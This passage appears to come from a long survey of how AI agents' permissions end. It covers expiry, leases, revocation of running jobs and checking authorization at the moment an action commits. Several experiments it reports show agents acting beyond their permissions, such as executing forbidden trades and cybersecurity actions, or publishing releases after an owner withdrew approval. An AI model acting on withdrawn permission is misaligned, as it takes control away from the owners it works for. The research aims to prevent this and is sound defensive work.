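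Having the executor read the full history instead of a memory isn't safe either. When it did so, it carried out none of the 72 forbidden purchases, but 25 of 192 forbidden trades and 43 of 128 forbidden cybersecurity actions. The cybersecurity rate, about 34%, was higher than that of any method in the table. In finance and cybersecurity, the executor therefore did better with a good record of current permissions than with the full history.

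Failed writes should be the easier of the two errors to catch, because the software records every update it rejects. In EAL-Bench, the software keeps the old memory after two rejections and continues. It could instead treat the permissions in that memory as unknown until an update succeeds, much as CUPMEM does with a user's commute after an injury. This would have prevented the patch on the forbidden machine, but it would also have delayed work under any permission the officer had left unchanged. The software doesn't reject a misread restatement, because the resulting record has the right format and cites real messages.

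## Ending a permission: expiry, task completion and revocation

The duty officer in the cybersecurity case withdrew a permission, and the agent's memory did not reflect the change. Permissions can also end without anyone withdrawing them, and even an agent with perfect notes needs some way to find out that this has happened. Suppose the owner approves version 4.2 on Monday with several limits, any of which can end the permission.

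| What ends the grant | The release agent's approval | What the system has to detect | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | It lapses at 6 pm on Friday | The time | Nobody wants the release after Tuesday, but the approval runs until Friday |
| A number of uses | It covers one publication | Each use | A request times out, and the system can't tell whether it counted |
| Completion of the task | It ends when customers have version 4.2 | That the task is finished | The company abandons the task, so it never finishes |
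| A changed condition | It ends if someone merges new code | The merge | Nobody connected the code to the approval |
| Withdrawal | It ends if the owner says so | The owner's decision | The message doesn't reach the service that publishes |

The grant ends at whichever of these comes first:

$$t_{\text{end}} = \min(t_{\text{date}},\; t_{\text{uses}},\; t_{\text{task}},\; t_{\text{condition}},\; t_{\text{withdrawal}})$$

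An expiry date is the easiest limit to enforce because checking it requires only a clock. But someone has to choose the date before anyone knows when the permission will stop being needed. A system that checks only the date therefore enforces an upper limit on how long the permission should last.

### Tokens that outlive their purpose

Agents usually prove their permission to outside services with an access token, a string that a service accepts until it expires or its issuer revokes it. Under OAuth, a standard for letting one application use an account in another, the application may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again.

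A token can stay valid after people stop wanting the work done, because its validity shows only that someone once granted access and that the token hasn't expired or been revoked. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, gives the example of an agent whose task ended on day 10 but whose token lasted 90 days. The employee involved left on day 30, and the agent used the token to read customer data on day 45. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells software for managing such access, but the example holds regardless.

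Something similar seems to have happened in August 2025, when attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from companies that had connected a chat agent, Drift, to their customer records in Salesforce. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft, which owns Drift, worked with Salesforce to revoke all of Drift's active tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 organisations that might be affected.

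The security company SpyCloud was one of the victims. Its *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes the company as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, yet a Drift token could still reach its Salesforce records. SpyCloud cut off the token when it learned of the breach. It doesn't say when it stopped being a customer, but if that was before August, the access lasted longer than it was needed.

Other victims still needed the connection. Cloudflare (2025), for example, used Drift to let website visitors get in touch. Its token still had a purpose, and the problem was theft. Kolhe presents the whole breach as a case of authorization outlasting intent, which fits SpyCloud much better than Cloudflare. The attackers were people, not an agent with outdated beliefs, but a service that accepts any unexpired token would have accepted one from a forgotten agent too.

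### Permissions that lapse unless renewed

A lease is a right that lapses after a fixed term unless its holder renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed leases for networks in which many workstations share a file server. Each workstation keeps local copies of files to avoid fetching them repeatedly, but a copy becomes stale if another workstation changes the file. Leases prevent this as follows:

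1. A workstation reads a file, and the server grants it a lease for a short term, such as ten seconds.
2. During the term, the workstation can use its copy without asking.
3. If another workstation wants to change the file, the server asks the leaseholder for permission. If the leaseholder doesn't answer, the server waits until the lease runs out.
4. When the term ends, the workstation has to contact the server again before it uses its copy.

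If a workstation crashes, other machines may have to wait for its lease to run out, but none of them reads stale data. This requires the machines' clocks to agree closely. Gray and Cheriton found that short leases performed well in tests on a real system.

A lease reverses the default of persistence from the frame problem. The agent must stop when the term ends unless it hears that it may continue, rather than continuing until it hears otherwise, as it could under an ordinary grant. A lost message can therefore interrupt legitimate work, but it can't keep a withdrawn permission usable beyond the current term.

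Shorter terms limit the damage from a missed withdrawal but require more renewals. Suppose a service learns of a withdrawal only when the permission comes up for renewal. If the withdrawal is equally likely to come at any moment, the permission stays usable for an average of half a term after it is withdrawn.

| Term | Renewals in the week | Longest use after withdrawal | Average use after withdrawal | Owner's time, at one minute per renewal |
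|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0 | 7 days | 3.5 days | none |
| 1 day | 6 | 24 hours | 12 hours | 6 minutes |
| 1 hour | 167 | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 2,015 | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 33 hours 35 minutes |

Hourly renewals would also need the owner to be awake all night, or the agent would stop until morning.

A simple model gives the best term. Let $r$ be the cost of one renewal, $w$ the number of withdrawals per hour, and $h$ the harm done in each hour that a withdrawn permission stays usable. For a term of $T$ hours, the cost per hour is

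$$C(T) = \frac{r}{T} + \frac{w\,h\,T}{2} \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad T^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{w\,h}}$$

Suppose owners withdraw permission once every 50 days, and each hour of use after that does $50 of harm. If each renewal takes a dollar's worth of someone's time, a lease term of about 6.9 hours minimizes the combined cost of renewals and harm. If software can renew the lease for a tenth of a cent, the best term is about 13 minutes. This calculation is based on harm building up steadily, which is wrong for an agent that can publish with a single command, so even a five-minute term may be too long for that agent.

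Grouping permissions can reduce the work of renewing them. Yin, Alvisi and colleagues introduced volume leases in *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*. A client holds long leases on individual files and one short lease on the whole group, and needs both to use a file. In simulations based on records of web traffic, volume leases cut message traffic at servers by 40% compared with a standard method. An agent with 20 permissions for one task could similarly renew a single lease on the task.

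Automatic renewal protects the owner only if it stops when the permission should end. The credentials stolen from Drift included refresh tokens, so shorter-lived access tokens alone probably wouldn't have helped much.

Replacing the credentials themselves regularly might have done more. Cloudflare now does this every week for the services connected to its Salesforce account. The attacker first logged in to that account about four and a half days before copying the data, so a weekly schedule would have had roughly a 65% chance (4.5 ÷ 7) of replacing the credential in that time. But the attacker might then have moved faster, or stolen the new credential too.

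### Long delegations and short ones

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a system meant for agents that run on a schedule when no person is present. It splits an agent's permission into two levels. (An unrelated system, also called AgentBound, restricts the programs that provide tools to agents.)

The owner signs a standing delegation, which names the agent and sets its maximum permissions, how often it runs and a final expiry date. The agent can't act on this delegation directly. Before each run, the software fetches the owner's current rules and creates a task delegation with a narrower scope, a short expiry and a reference to that version of the rules.

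Suppose an agent manages a company's advertising under a 90-day standing delegation, and each run gets a task delegation that lasts ten minutes. On day 20, the owner adds a rule that a person must review every new campaign. From the next run on, the agent has to get that review, and the owner doesn't need to reauthorize the agent. If the owner cancels the standing delegation, the software creates no more task delegations, and any existing one expires within ten minutes.

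AgentBound combines the delegation, the owner's rules and a description of what the action does on the target site, and applies the strictest of the three. A person's approval can satisfy a rule that requires review, but it can't permit something the delegation forbids.

Kaul and colleagues define a benchmark for AgentBound but report no results from it. The design also leaves part of Kolhe's problem unsolved, because fetching the latest rules shows whether the owner has changed them but not whether the owner still wants the work. If the company drops the product on day 30 and nobody cancels the standing delegation, the software can keep creating new task delegations for another 60 days.

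### Withdrawing access when a subtask ends

To end a permission when its purpose ends, software needs a reliable sign that the purpose has ended. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests one approach with PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools. Before the task begins, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what is forbidden, and which events end each temporary grant.

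In the main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. It needs the second file for only part of the task.

| Step | The agent | PORTICO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts the task | Gives it the first file, that file's tests and the command to run them |
| 2 | Tries to read some packaging notes | Refuses, because the contract forbids it |
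| 3 | Requests the second file | Finds a matching rule in the contract and issues handles for the file |
| 4 | Reads and edits the second file | Allows both |
| 5 | Runs the tests, which pass | Withdraws the handles |
| 6 | Tries an old handle again | Refuses |

A handle is a reference that works only for one file and one kind of action, and only until its grant ends. After step 5, the agent may still remember the file's name and contents, but it can't open or change the file without a new grant.

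The agent can't close or extend a grant by writing that it has finished. PORTICO counts only trusted events, such as a test run that it started itself, a change of phase in the workflow software, or a decision by an authenticated person. Reopening a closed grant also requires a new trusted event. These rules guard against the mistake from EAL-Bench in which an agent's own log became the source of a permission.

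Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same points but never withdrew them. The main model was Qwen3-Coder 30B.

| Test | With withdrawal | Without withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent could reread a file after its grant had closed | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Scripted write through an old handle went ahead | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Model's forbidden file, version-control or network action went ahead | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
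| Tasks completed in supplementary runs on real software | 31 of 42 | 42 of 42 |

The first three results follow almost directly from the design, since the comparison system couldn't withdraw anything. They mainly confirm that PORTICO works as intended. The last row is more informative because it shows that withdrawing access can stop legitimate work. The failures arose when a contract closed a grant too early or provided no trusted way to reopen it, or when the agent didn't ask for a new one. Passing tests don't always mean a subtask is over, because the agent may still have edits to make.

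The reduction in task completion varied between tests. In the main runs on real software, PORTICO and the version without withdrawal both completed all 14 tasks. In a larger set of artificial tasks, PORTICO completed 87% of runs, compared with 97% for a fixed list of permissions, though the fixed list allowed actions outside the task in some runs. A version of PORTICO that couldn't grant anything beyond the initial access completed only 21%. In a small follow-up, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three tasks both with and without withdrawal, which is weak evidence that withdrawal reduces completion less for stronger models.

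These results all depend on the contract, because PORTICO grants too much if the contract does. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write. PORTICO also can't control tools the agent can reach without going through PORTICO.

### Subagents and jobs that are still running

A long-running agent often hands work to other programs. Suppose the release agent queues a job on Wednesday to publish version 4.2 at midnight on Thursday. On Thursday afternoon the owner withdraws the approval. The company cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and sees its process exit. At midnight the queue still starts the job, which uses the publishing service's own credentials, and the release goes out.

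Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a shutdown can't rule this out.

| What the company sees | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The task system acknowledges the cancellation | The work continues, because cancellation is only a request |
| The agent's process exits | Subagents, timers and queued jobs carry on |
| The issuer revokes the agent's token | Other tokens derived from it still work, and services finish jobs they have already accepted |
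| One service reports that it has no work left | A message is on its way to it from another service |

Revoking a permission shouldn't stop everything the agent started, because some of that work may have separate approval. Suppose the publishing job also contains an urgent security fix, and the head of security has also approved the job. Call the owner's approval A and the security approval B. The minimal sets of approvals that support the job are $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ if either is enough, or only $\{A, B\}$ if the job needs both. De Kleer's truth maintenance system labels beliefs in much the same way. When the owner withdraws A, the job must stop if it needs both approvals. If it needs only one, it may continue, but only after the system checks that B is still valid and records that the job now relies on it.

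Zhu and Wang define a state they call root-scoped quiescence, in which a withdrawn top-level approval, the root, can no longer cause any new protected action. Their method for establishing it works as follows:

1. A central ledger retires the approval, so that nobody can issue or delegate further permissions under it. At the same moment, the ledger fixes the list of services to check and of messages already sent under the approval.
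2. Each service that could carry out a protected action installs a fence, a rule that rejects any later action relying on the retired approval.
3. Each service accounts for its remaining tasks, tokens, timers and queued jobs. Every one must have ended, lost its power to act, committed its action before the fence, or switched to another valid approval.
4. The system matches the messages. If $T$ is the fixed list, $O$ the messages that services report sending, and $B$ the messages with a final outcome, it requires $O = T = B$. It compares individual messages, because in a simple count a lost message and a duplicate would cancel out.
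5. A separate program checks the evidence and gives a verdict.

The verdict is "quiescent" if everything is accounted for and "not quiescent" if the program finds work that could still act. If evidence is missing, the verdict is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't make it count as success.

A verdict can be "quiescent" even if something happened after the withdrawal. Suppose the owner withdraws approval at 3:00, the publishing service accepts the release at 3:02, and the service installs its fence at 3:04. The release stands, but the service has to record it with a receipt showing that it came before the fence.

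Zhu and Wang tested the fence by having a worker schedule an action before the withdrawal and attempt it afterwards. The action went through with only a cancellation, and also when the ledger had retired the approval but no fence was in place. It failed with a fence, including after a restart and when a second process had loaded its data before the withdrawal. All 17 test cases gave the expected results, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 deliberately falsified records.

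These tests ran on one machine with simulated actions, so they don't show that existing online services can support the method. The method requires every service to list its remaining work and block actions under a retired approval. Zhu and Wang prove that if a service does neither, no outside observer can always give the right verdict. A company whose agent uses many outside services would probably get an "indeterminate" verdict quite often, though it would learn which services to contact.

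A related problem is that an agent may keep a cached copy of a document after losing access to the original, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*.

### Whether frequent requests make approval meaningless

People who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them. If a permission had to be renewed every hour, an owner would get the same question 167 times in a week, and the answer would nearly always be yes.

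How much this matters depends on what the owner is approving. Suppose, using invented figures, that an owner who gets one request a day catches 90% of those that should be refused, while an owner who gets one an hour reads only a tenth of the requests and so catches 9%. The second owner is a tenth as likely to stop a single dangerous action, such as deleting a database.

The comparison changes when a permission comes up for renewal repeatedly. If the chance of catching a bad permission at each request is $p$ and requests come every $T$ hours, catching it takes about $T/p$ hours on average. That is 27 hours for the daily owner and only 11 for the hourly one, who has many more chances. This assumes that the owner considers each request afresh. An owner who clicks yes out of habit may never notice the bad permission. The hourly owner also spends far more time on requests.

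The objection is a good reason not to send every renewal to a person, but permissions can still expire, because software can renew many of them. AgentBound issues a new task delegation for each run without asking the owner, and PORTICO grants access to extra files under rules that someone wrote before the task began. For the release agent, software could renew the approval every few minutes while the code is unchanged and the owner hasn't withdrawn it, and ask the owner only if someone merges new code.

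Zhou and Zhang describe several other ways to reduce approval requests. Some systems apply the user's saved rules first and ask only about actions the rules don't cover. Others predict what the user would choose, or steer the agent towards plans that need fewer approvals. But a saved rule such as "always allow publishing" is itself a permission, often without an end date, so it can become outdated too. A company could give such rules expiry dates and ask people to review them every month or so, when they may have more time to think.

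### What revocation can't undo

Revocation prevents future use of a permission, but it doesn't reverse what an agent or anyone else has already done with it. If an agent has already published a release when the owner withdraws permission to publish, the owner can ask it to restore the previous version, but some customers may already have used the new one. The agent may also need a new permission to restore the old version, since the withdrawal covers any further publishing.

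Copied information is even harder to recover. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the Drift connections three days later, which could protect only the data that the attacker hadn't taken. Cloudflare learned of the theft three days after the revocation.

Cloudflare also found 104 of its own access tokens in the copied text of the support cases. These would have kept working after Salesloft revoked the Drift connections, because they were separate grants. Cloudflare had to replace each one, though it saw no suspicious use of any. It also urged customers to replace any credentials they had shared in a support case.

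Similarly, when PORTICO withdraws access to a file, the file's contents may still be in the model's context, where the model can use them in its next answer. Removing the text from the context would help, but not if the agent has already copied it into a summary, a memory file or a message to another agent.

Withdrawing permission can also fail to stop an action already under way. If the publishing service approves the release just before the owner withdraws permission and carries it out just afterwards, the withdrawal comes too late to affect the check. PORTICO's tests avoided this by handling one request at a time. A system that handles many at once would have to process the withdrawal before the action takes effect, or check the handle again immediately before it does.

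## Checking permission at the moment an action takes effect

The approval can be withdrawn after the publishing service checks it but before the service publishes. This interval between checking a condition and acting on it is called the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Checking later shortens the gap, but to close it, a system has to check and act in a single step at the commit point, the last moment when it can still withhold the effect.

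### An old flaw in operating systems

Researchers had described this flaw in operating systems by the 1970s. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, give the standard example from Unix. A program with full control of the machine has to save data to a file for an ordinary user, and should do so only if that user could write to the file without help. It makes two calls:

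1. `access` asks whether the user may write to the file named `/tmp/X`. The answer is yes.
2. `open` opens the file named `/tmp/X` for writing.

After the program checks the user's permission but before it opens the file, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file. The program then opens the password file, which it never checked.

An attack like this can work only if the program leaves an interval between checking and acting, and someone untrusted can change the object during that interval. Bishop and Dilger point out that a program can avoid the problem by using a file descriptor, a direct reference to a file that is already open. The system looks up a file's name each time the program uses it, but no other process can redirect a descriptor.

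A direct reference ensures the program acts on the object it checked, but that object may no longer be the right one. If the release agent keeps the address it looked up on Monday and production moves to another machine before Friday, the agent will still reach the old machine.

Checking more often doesn't close the gap either. In *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Dean and Hu (2004) proved that no portable method can reliably fix the `access` and `open` problem without changing the system calls. They proposed repeating the check several times, so that an attacker would have to win the race every time. In a 2005 paper with the same main title, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues described an attack that nearly always beat this defence. They also broke a stronger version and concluded that privileged programs should never use `access`.

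The gap can cause serious trouble even without an attacker. In October 2025 it disrupted DynamoDB, a database service that much of Amazon's cloud depends on, for nearly three hours in one region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes one program that plans which machines should answer requests, and several copies of another that put the plans into effect. Each copy checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One copy passed this check but was then unusually delayed, while another applied a much newer plan. The delayed copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan, which left the service without any addresses.

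Each write was a transaction, so two copies writing at once couldn't leave a mixture of plans. But the check that the plan was newer ran before the transaction, and its result was out of date by the time the write happened.

AI agents often leave longer gaps between checking something and acting on it, because a model may reason, use other tools or wait for a person in between. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this problem in AI agents, and it used 66 tasks. The share of executed runs with the vulnerability fell from 12% to 8% when the study combined rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes, and merging a checking tool with the tool that acts on its result. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review from July 2026, lists only one other paper on this gap, which found the vulnerability in ten open-source agents that operate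 web browsers.

### Version checks

Web servers have long offered a way to join the check to the action. Suppose an agent wants to change a support ticket that is at version 7:

1. The agent reads the ticket, and the server includes a tag that identifies version 7.
2. The agent sends its change with that tag in a header called `If-Match`.
3. The server compares the tag with the ticket's current one. If they match, it applies the change and the ticket moves to version 8.
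4. If they differ, the server must leave the ticket alone and return error 412, "Precondition Failed".

*Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia* reproduces the original rule, which dates from the 1990s. Fielding, who edited a later version of the standard, explains that such conditions prevent lost updates, in which one client accidentally overwrites another's work. A condition like this on each write would have stopped the slow copy in Amazon's outage, because a different plan had taken effect since the copy compared its own plan with the one in force.

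http.dev's *If-Match* recommends responding to a refusal by fetching the ticket again, redoing the change against the ticket's current state, and sending the result with the new tag. If the agent fetched the new tag but resent its old text, the request would pass the check and overwrite the other person's change.

A matching tag shows only that the ticket hasn't changed. Withdrawing an owner's approval doesn't change the ticket, so the tag still matches. Santos-Grueiro tested several checks with one service holding the ticket and another holding the approval. The ticket stayed at version 7 throughout, and the approval ended either before the final check or just after it. For each combination of check and timing, the result was the same in all 15 runs.

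| Check | Approval ended before the check | Approval ended after the check |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket service compares versions as it writes | Change applied | Change applied |
| The agent's software asks both services again, then writes | Change refused | Change applied |
| The approval service issues a single-use reservation, which the ticket service uses up as it writes | Change refused | Change refused |

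All three methods allowed the change when the approval stayed in force. The reservation in the last row closes the gap between two services, but it has a drawback, explained below.

### Two valid answers that don't add up to a permission

A service could check the version and the approval together and still get the wrong result, if its two answers come from different approvals. Santos-Grueiro's example again concerns a support ticket:

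1. The owner gives approval 3 for a status change when the ticket is at version 7.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which moves to version 8.
3. The owner gives approval 4 for the same status change at version 8.
4. The owner withdraws approval 4. Nobody withdraws approval 3, so the approval service still lists it as live.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the approval live? | Yes | No | Yes, from approval 3 |
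| Does its version match the ticket? | No, it was for version 7 | Yes | Yes, from approval 4 |
| Does anyone permit the change? | No | No | No, but both checks pass |

If a program checks separately whether a live approval exists and whether an approval matches the version, both checks correctly pass even though the owner has revoked the only approval for version 8. The live approval is for a different version. This can happen without an attacker forging anything.

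To rule this out, Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization. At the commit point, one complete justification has to supply everything the action needs:

| Part | What must be true at that moment | In the Friday release |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The permission is in force and covers this exact effect | The owner has approved publishing version 4.2 to production and hasn't withdrawn the approval |
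| Premises | The facts that the permission depends on still hold | The code is unchanged, and the address still belongs to production |
| Dependencies | Whatever had to finish first has finished | The security review is complete |
| Binding | The request matches the effect that the permission covers | The command publishes version 4.2, not 4.3 |
| Eligibility | This path may still act | Nobody has cancelled this run or replaced it with another |

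The late fix and the server move would each make a premise fail, and the owner's withdrawal would make the grant fail. Premises, dependencies and eligibility conditions are optional, but every policy requires a grant and a binding.

In symbols, let $\sigma$ be the current state of the services, $c$ the exact effect that the agent requests, and $\Pi$ the policy that lists the evidence such an effect requires. A candidate justification $J$ contains a grant $g_J$, premises $P_J$, dependencies $O_J$, a binding $b_J$ and an eligibility claim $e_J$. It is valid if

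$$\begin{aligned}
\mathsf{Valid}_\Pi(\sigma,c,J) \equiv\;& \mathsf{Live}_\sigma(g_J,c) \land \mathsf{Current}_\sigma(P_J) \land \mathsf{Ready}_\sigma(O_J) \\
&\land \mathsf{Bound}(b_J,c) \land \mathsf{Eligible}_\sigma(e_J) \\
&\land \mathsf{Shape}_\Pi(J) \land \mathsf{Trusted}_\Pi(J) \land \mathsf{Coherent}(J)
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines are the five parts in the table. $\mathsf{Shape}$ means that $J$ contains each required claim exactly once, $\mathsf{Trusted}$ that each claim comes from a service entitled to make it, and $\mathsf{Coherent}$ that every claim names the same justification. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of candidates for the action, the action may go ahead when

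$$\exists J \in \mathcal{C}:\ \mathsf{Valid}_\Pi(\sigma,c,J)$$

At least one candidate must pass every test by itself. The faulty ticket check only requires that each test have some candidate that passes it, even if no single candidate passes them all. $\mathsf{Coherent}$ is the only condition that rejects the mixture, because the mixture's grant refers to approval 3 and its version refers to approval 4.

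An action is still permitted if one of its justifications fails but another holds. If two managers have each approved the release and one withdraws, the other's approval is still enough. Similarly, if approval 4 were live again, the service would reject the mixture but accept the complete set of claims from approval 4.

Santos-Grueiro found mixtures like this only in cases built to contain them, so nobody knows how often they occur in deployed products. Mismatches between a request and its approval are better documented.

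### Where the check has to happen

Santos-Grueiro built a program called CommitGate to apply this condition. It collects signed claims from the services that own each fact and looks for a complete candidate. If it finds one, it passes the request to the service that makes the change. That service checks again as part of the write, for instance while holding a lock on the record. The first check can refuse a request that cannot succeed and report which evidence is missing, but its approval is provisional because it may stop being valid immediately afterwards.

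The agent can name the candidates it wants to use, but it can't supply or alter the claims. This protects against the false authority in EAL-Bench, where an agent acted on permissions that existed only in its memory. An invented permission in the agent's notes would have no matching record at the approval service, so the request would fail.

Each method was tested on 12 permitted and 12 forbidden actions across three systems. Rereading the resource just before acting still let through 9 of the 12 forbidden actions, including all three whose permission ended after the check. CommitGate combined with a checking service blocked all 12 and allowed every permitted action. A service that applied the whole condition by itself did equally well, so the protection doesn't require CommitGate.

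The policy has to tie each approval to the specific facts that the action depends on. In a set of nine actions where only unrelated things had changed, the services allowed all nine when they used those facts, but refused all nine when they used a counter that went up with any change to the service. A cautious designer might list every fact in the policy, but the agent would then have to ask for approval again whenever someone corrected a typo elsewhere.

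### Approvals that outlived a change

The seventeen security advisories in Santos-Grueiro's survey show that products get this wrong. In five of them, an approval still applied after something had changed. In four of these, someone could rewrite a script after a person had approved running it, make a familiar command name refer to another program, redirect a link to a folder, or edit an approved entry in a settings file. In the fifth, an action already waiting in a queue still ran after the operator tightened the policy.

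Vendors classified four of these five advisories as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws. They did not apply that label to any of the other twelve, in which the approval never covered the action, so a search for it would miss most cases of agents exceeding an approval. Each fix checks one fact, usually when the action runs. Thirteen of the seventeen advisories concern a single product.

Common agent software has the gap too. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can save a risky action, wait for a person to approve it, and then run it. The version that Santos-Grueiro tested doesn't reread the approval or the facts before running the action. In 23 runs where an owner changed something during this pause, LangChain made 28 changes without valid permission. With CommitGate's check added, it made none of the 28. The model had no turn between the owner's change and the action, so it couldn't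 have stopped the action, however careful it was.

An agent's own action can also end its permission for the next one. All five models in the study sometimes put two approved changes to the same ticket into one message. The first change moved the ticket from version 7 to version 8, so the second no longer had an approval for the current version, but LangChain still applied it.

### What agents do when permission changes

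When the model does get a turn, its behaviour depends heavily on what information it receives. Santos-Grueiro gave agents 18 tasks on simulated workplace services, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, an owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received either no signal, a factual notice of the change, or access to a tool that reported the current status. Each model had 36 runs with a change under each of these three setups. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without permission, when nothing outside the model checked whether it had permission.

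| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Agent used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

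Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.

The first column is partly unfair to the models because, without a signal, the agents' ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. In the other 22, any agent that finished the task necessarily did so without permission. But even in the 14 cases where the tools could reveal the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without permission 8 times and Sonnet 5.5 did so 9 times.

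The notice worked because it reached the agent without the agent having to ask. The status tool gave access to the same facts, but Sonnet used it in only a third of the runs. In the clinic-booking experiment, giving an agent the current location also helped far more than reminding it to look the location up. GPT-5.6 Sol used such a tool well, but a designer can't count on every model to do so.

To check that the results weren't due to variation between runs, Santos-Grueiro also compared pairs of runs that were identical until the change. When a notice arrived, completions without permission fell from 17 to 0 among GPT's 20 pairs and from 29 to 0 among Sonnet's 34. The tasks are synthetic, and each ran only once per condition.

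A notice also has to arrive in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the agent sent its final request together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it. Similarly, an owner can change their mind after the agent has read its last message.

Ordinary tests may not reveal these failures. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and withdrew the customer's permission just before the agent's first change to the account. Four of the five models completed all three tasks without permission, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

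Warnings can also make models too cautious. In another experiment, the agent saw the result of a validity check and had to commit or abort the action, with no chance to check again. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4 of 215 invalid actions but also aborted all 54 valid ones. Sonnet 5.5 committed none of the invalid actions but only 22 of the valid ones. A check outside the model avoids this trade-off when the check has the right facts.

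### The coding tasks

The experiment closest to the Friday release used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each agent fixed an old bug in a software library, ran the tests, and published the result. It had separate permissions for production and for staging, a place to try software first. Its instructions were to publish to staging if it lost permission for production.

Santos-Grueiro ran two such tasks twice with each of three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5) under four conditions, for a total of 12 runs per condition.

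| Permission for production | What the publishing service checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in force | Permission and code version | 12 published to production |
| Withdrawn without a signal | Code version only | 12 published to production without permission |
| Withdrawn without a signal | Permission and code version | 11 published to staging, 1 stopped |
| Withdrawn, with a signal | Permission and code version | 12 published to staging |

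The agents' instructions named a command for checking the current status, but no agent used it before its first attempt to publish. All the code passed its tests, including the code in the 12 releases that nobody had permitted. The other two models rarely finished the task even when nothing changed, so their runs provide little evidence about permission.

The full check blocked every forbidden release, which follows from its design. The agent's behavior after a refusal is more informative, since it could have tried to get around the block or given up. In 11 of 12 runs, it switched to the target it was allowed to use. But its instructions had specified this fallback, and real tasks won't always have one.

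In 42 of the workplace study's 108 protected runs with a change, the agent still had a permitted way to continue, such as renewing an outdated fact. GPT-5.6 Sol found a permitted way in 30 of those 42 runs, but Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 16.

### Reservations between two services

A single service can check everything under one lock. But the owner's approval is often in one system and the resource in another, and a write in the second can't stop the approval from changing in the first. Santos-Grueiro handles this with a reservation, a short-lived permission that one service issues for another to use once:

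1. The approval service confirms that a complete justification is valid.
2. It issues a reservation that names the exact effect, the version of the resource, an expiry time and a random number.
3. The resource service checks the reservation, uses it up and makes the change in one step.
4. If anyone presents the same reservation again, the service recognises the number and refuses.

The approval can end between steps 2 and 3. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, set to expire at tick 12. The owner withdrew the approval at tick 11. The resource service still accepted the reservation up to tick 12 and refused it at tick 13. Like a lease, a reservation can stay valid after the approval is withdrawn, because the service that relies on it doesn't check the approval again.

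If a reservation lasts for a time $\tau$ and each service's clock is within $\epsilon$ of the true time, the change happens at most

$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

after the reservation was issued. With a one-second reservation and clocks that are accurate to a millisecond, that is 1.002 seconds. A reservation has to cover only the last step of an action, so it can be much shorter than a lease on a whole task.

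A reservation must last long enough for the program to use it. When a single program ran 16 requests at once with 100-millisecond reservations, almost none finished in time, because the program typically took 342 milliseconds to use a reservation after receiving it. With a separate program for each request, about 96% finished within 100 milliseconds, and at least 99.7% finished in time when reservations lasted 300 milliseconds. An agent's software should therefore ask for the reservation after the model has written its final request, since waiting for another response from the model could easily take longer than the reservation lasts.

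When all 16 requests concerned the same record, only one succeeded, however long the reservations lasted. The first change created a new version of the record, and the other 15 reservations were for the old version. This is correct behaviour, but agents that share a busy record would spend a lot of effort on requests that fail.

CommitGate accounted for less than one millisecond, on average, of the about 47 to 57 milliseconds it took to reserve and make a change. This figure comes from a comparison with a simpler program that issued and used the same reservations, so it excludes the delay from the reservations themselves. Running the two services on separate machines added another 2.4 to 3.0 milliseconds.

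An owner who needs a withdrawal of approval to take effect immediately would need either reservations that the approval service can cancel or a write that both services commit together. A rival system, CONTINUITY, rechecks at the last step whether the approval still stands, but in Santos-Grueiro's tests it applied an approval for version 7 to a ticket at version 8.

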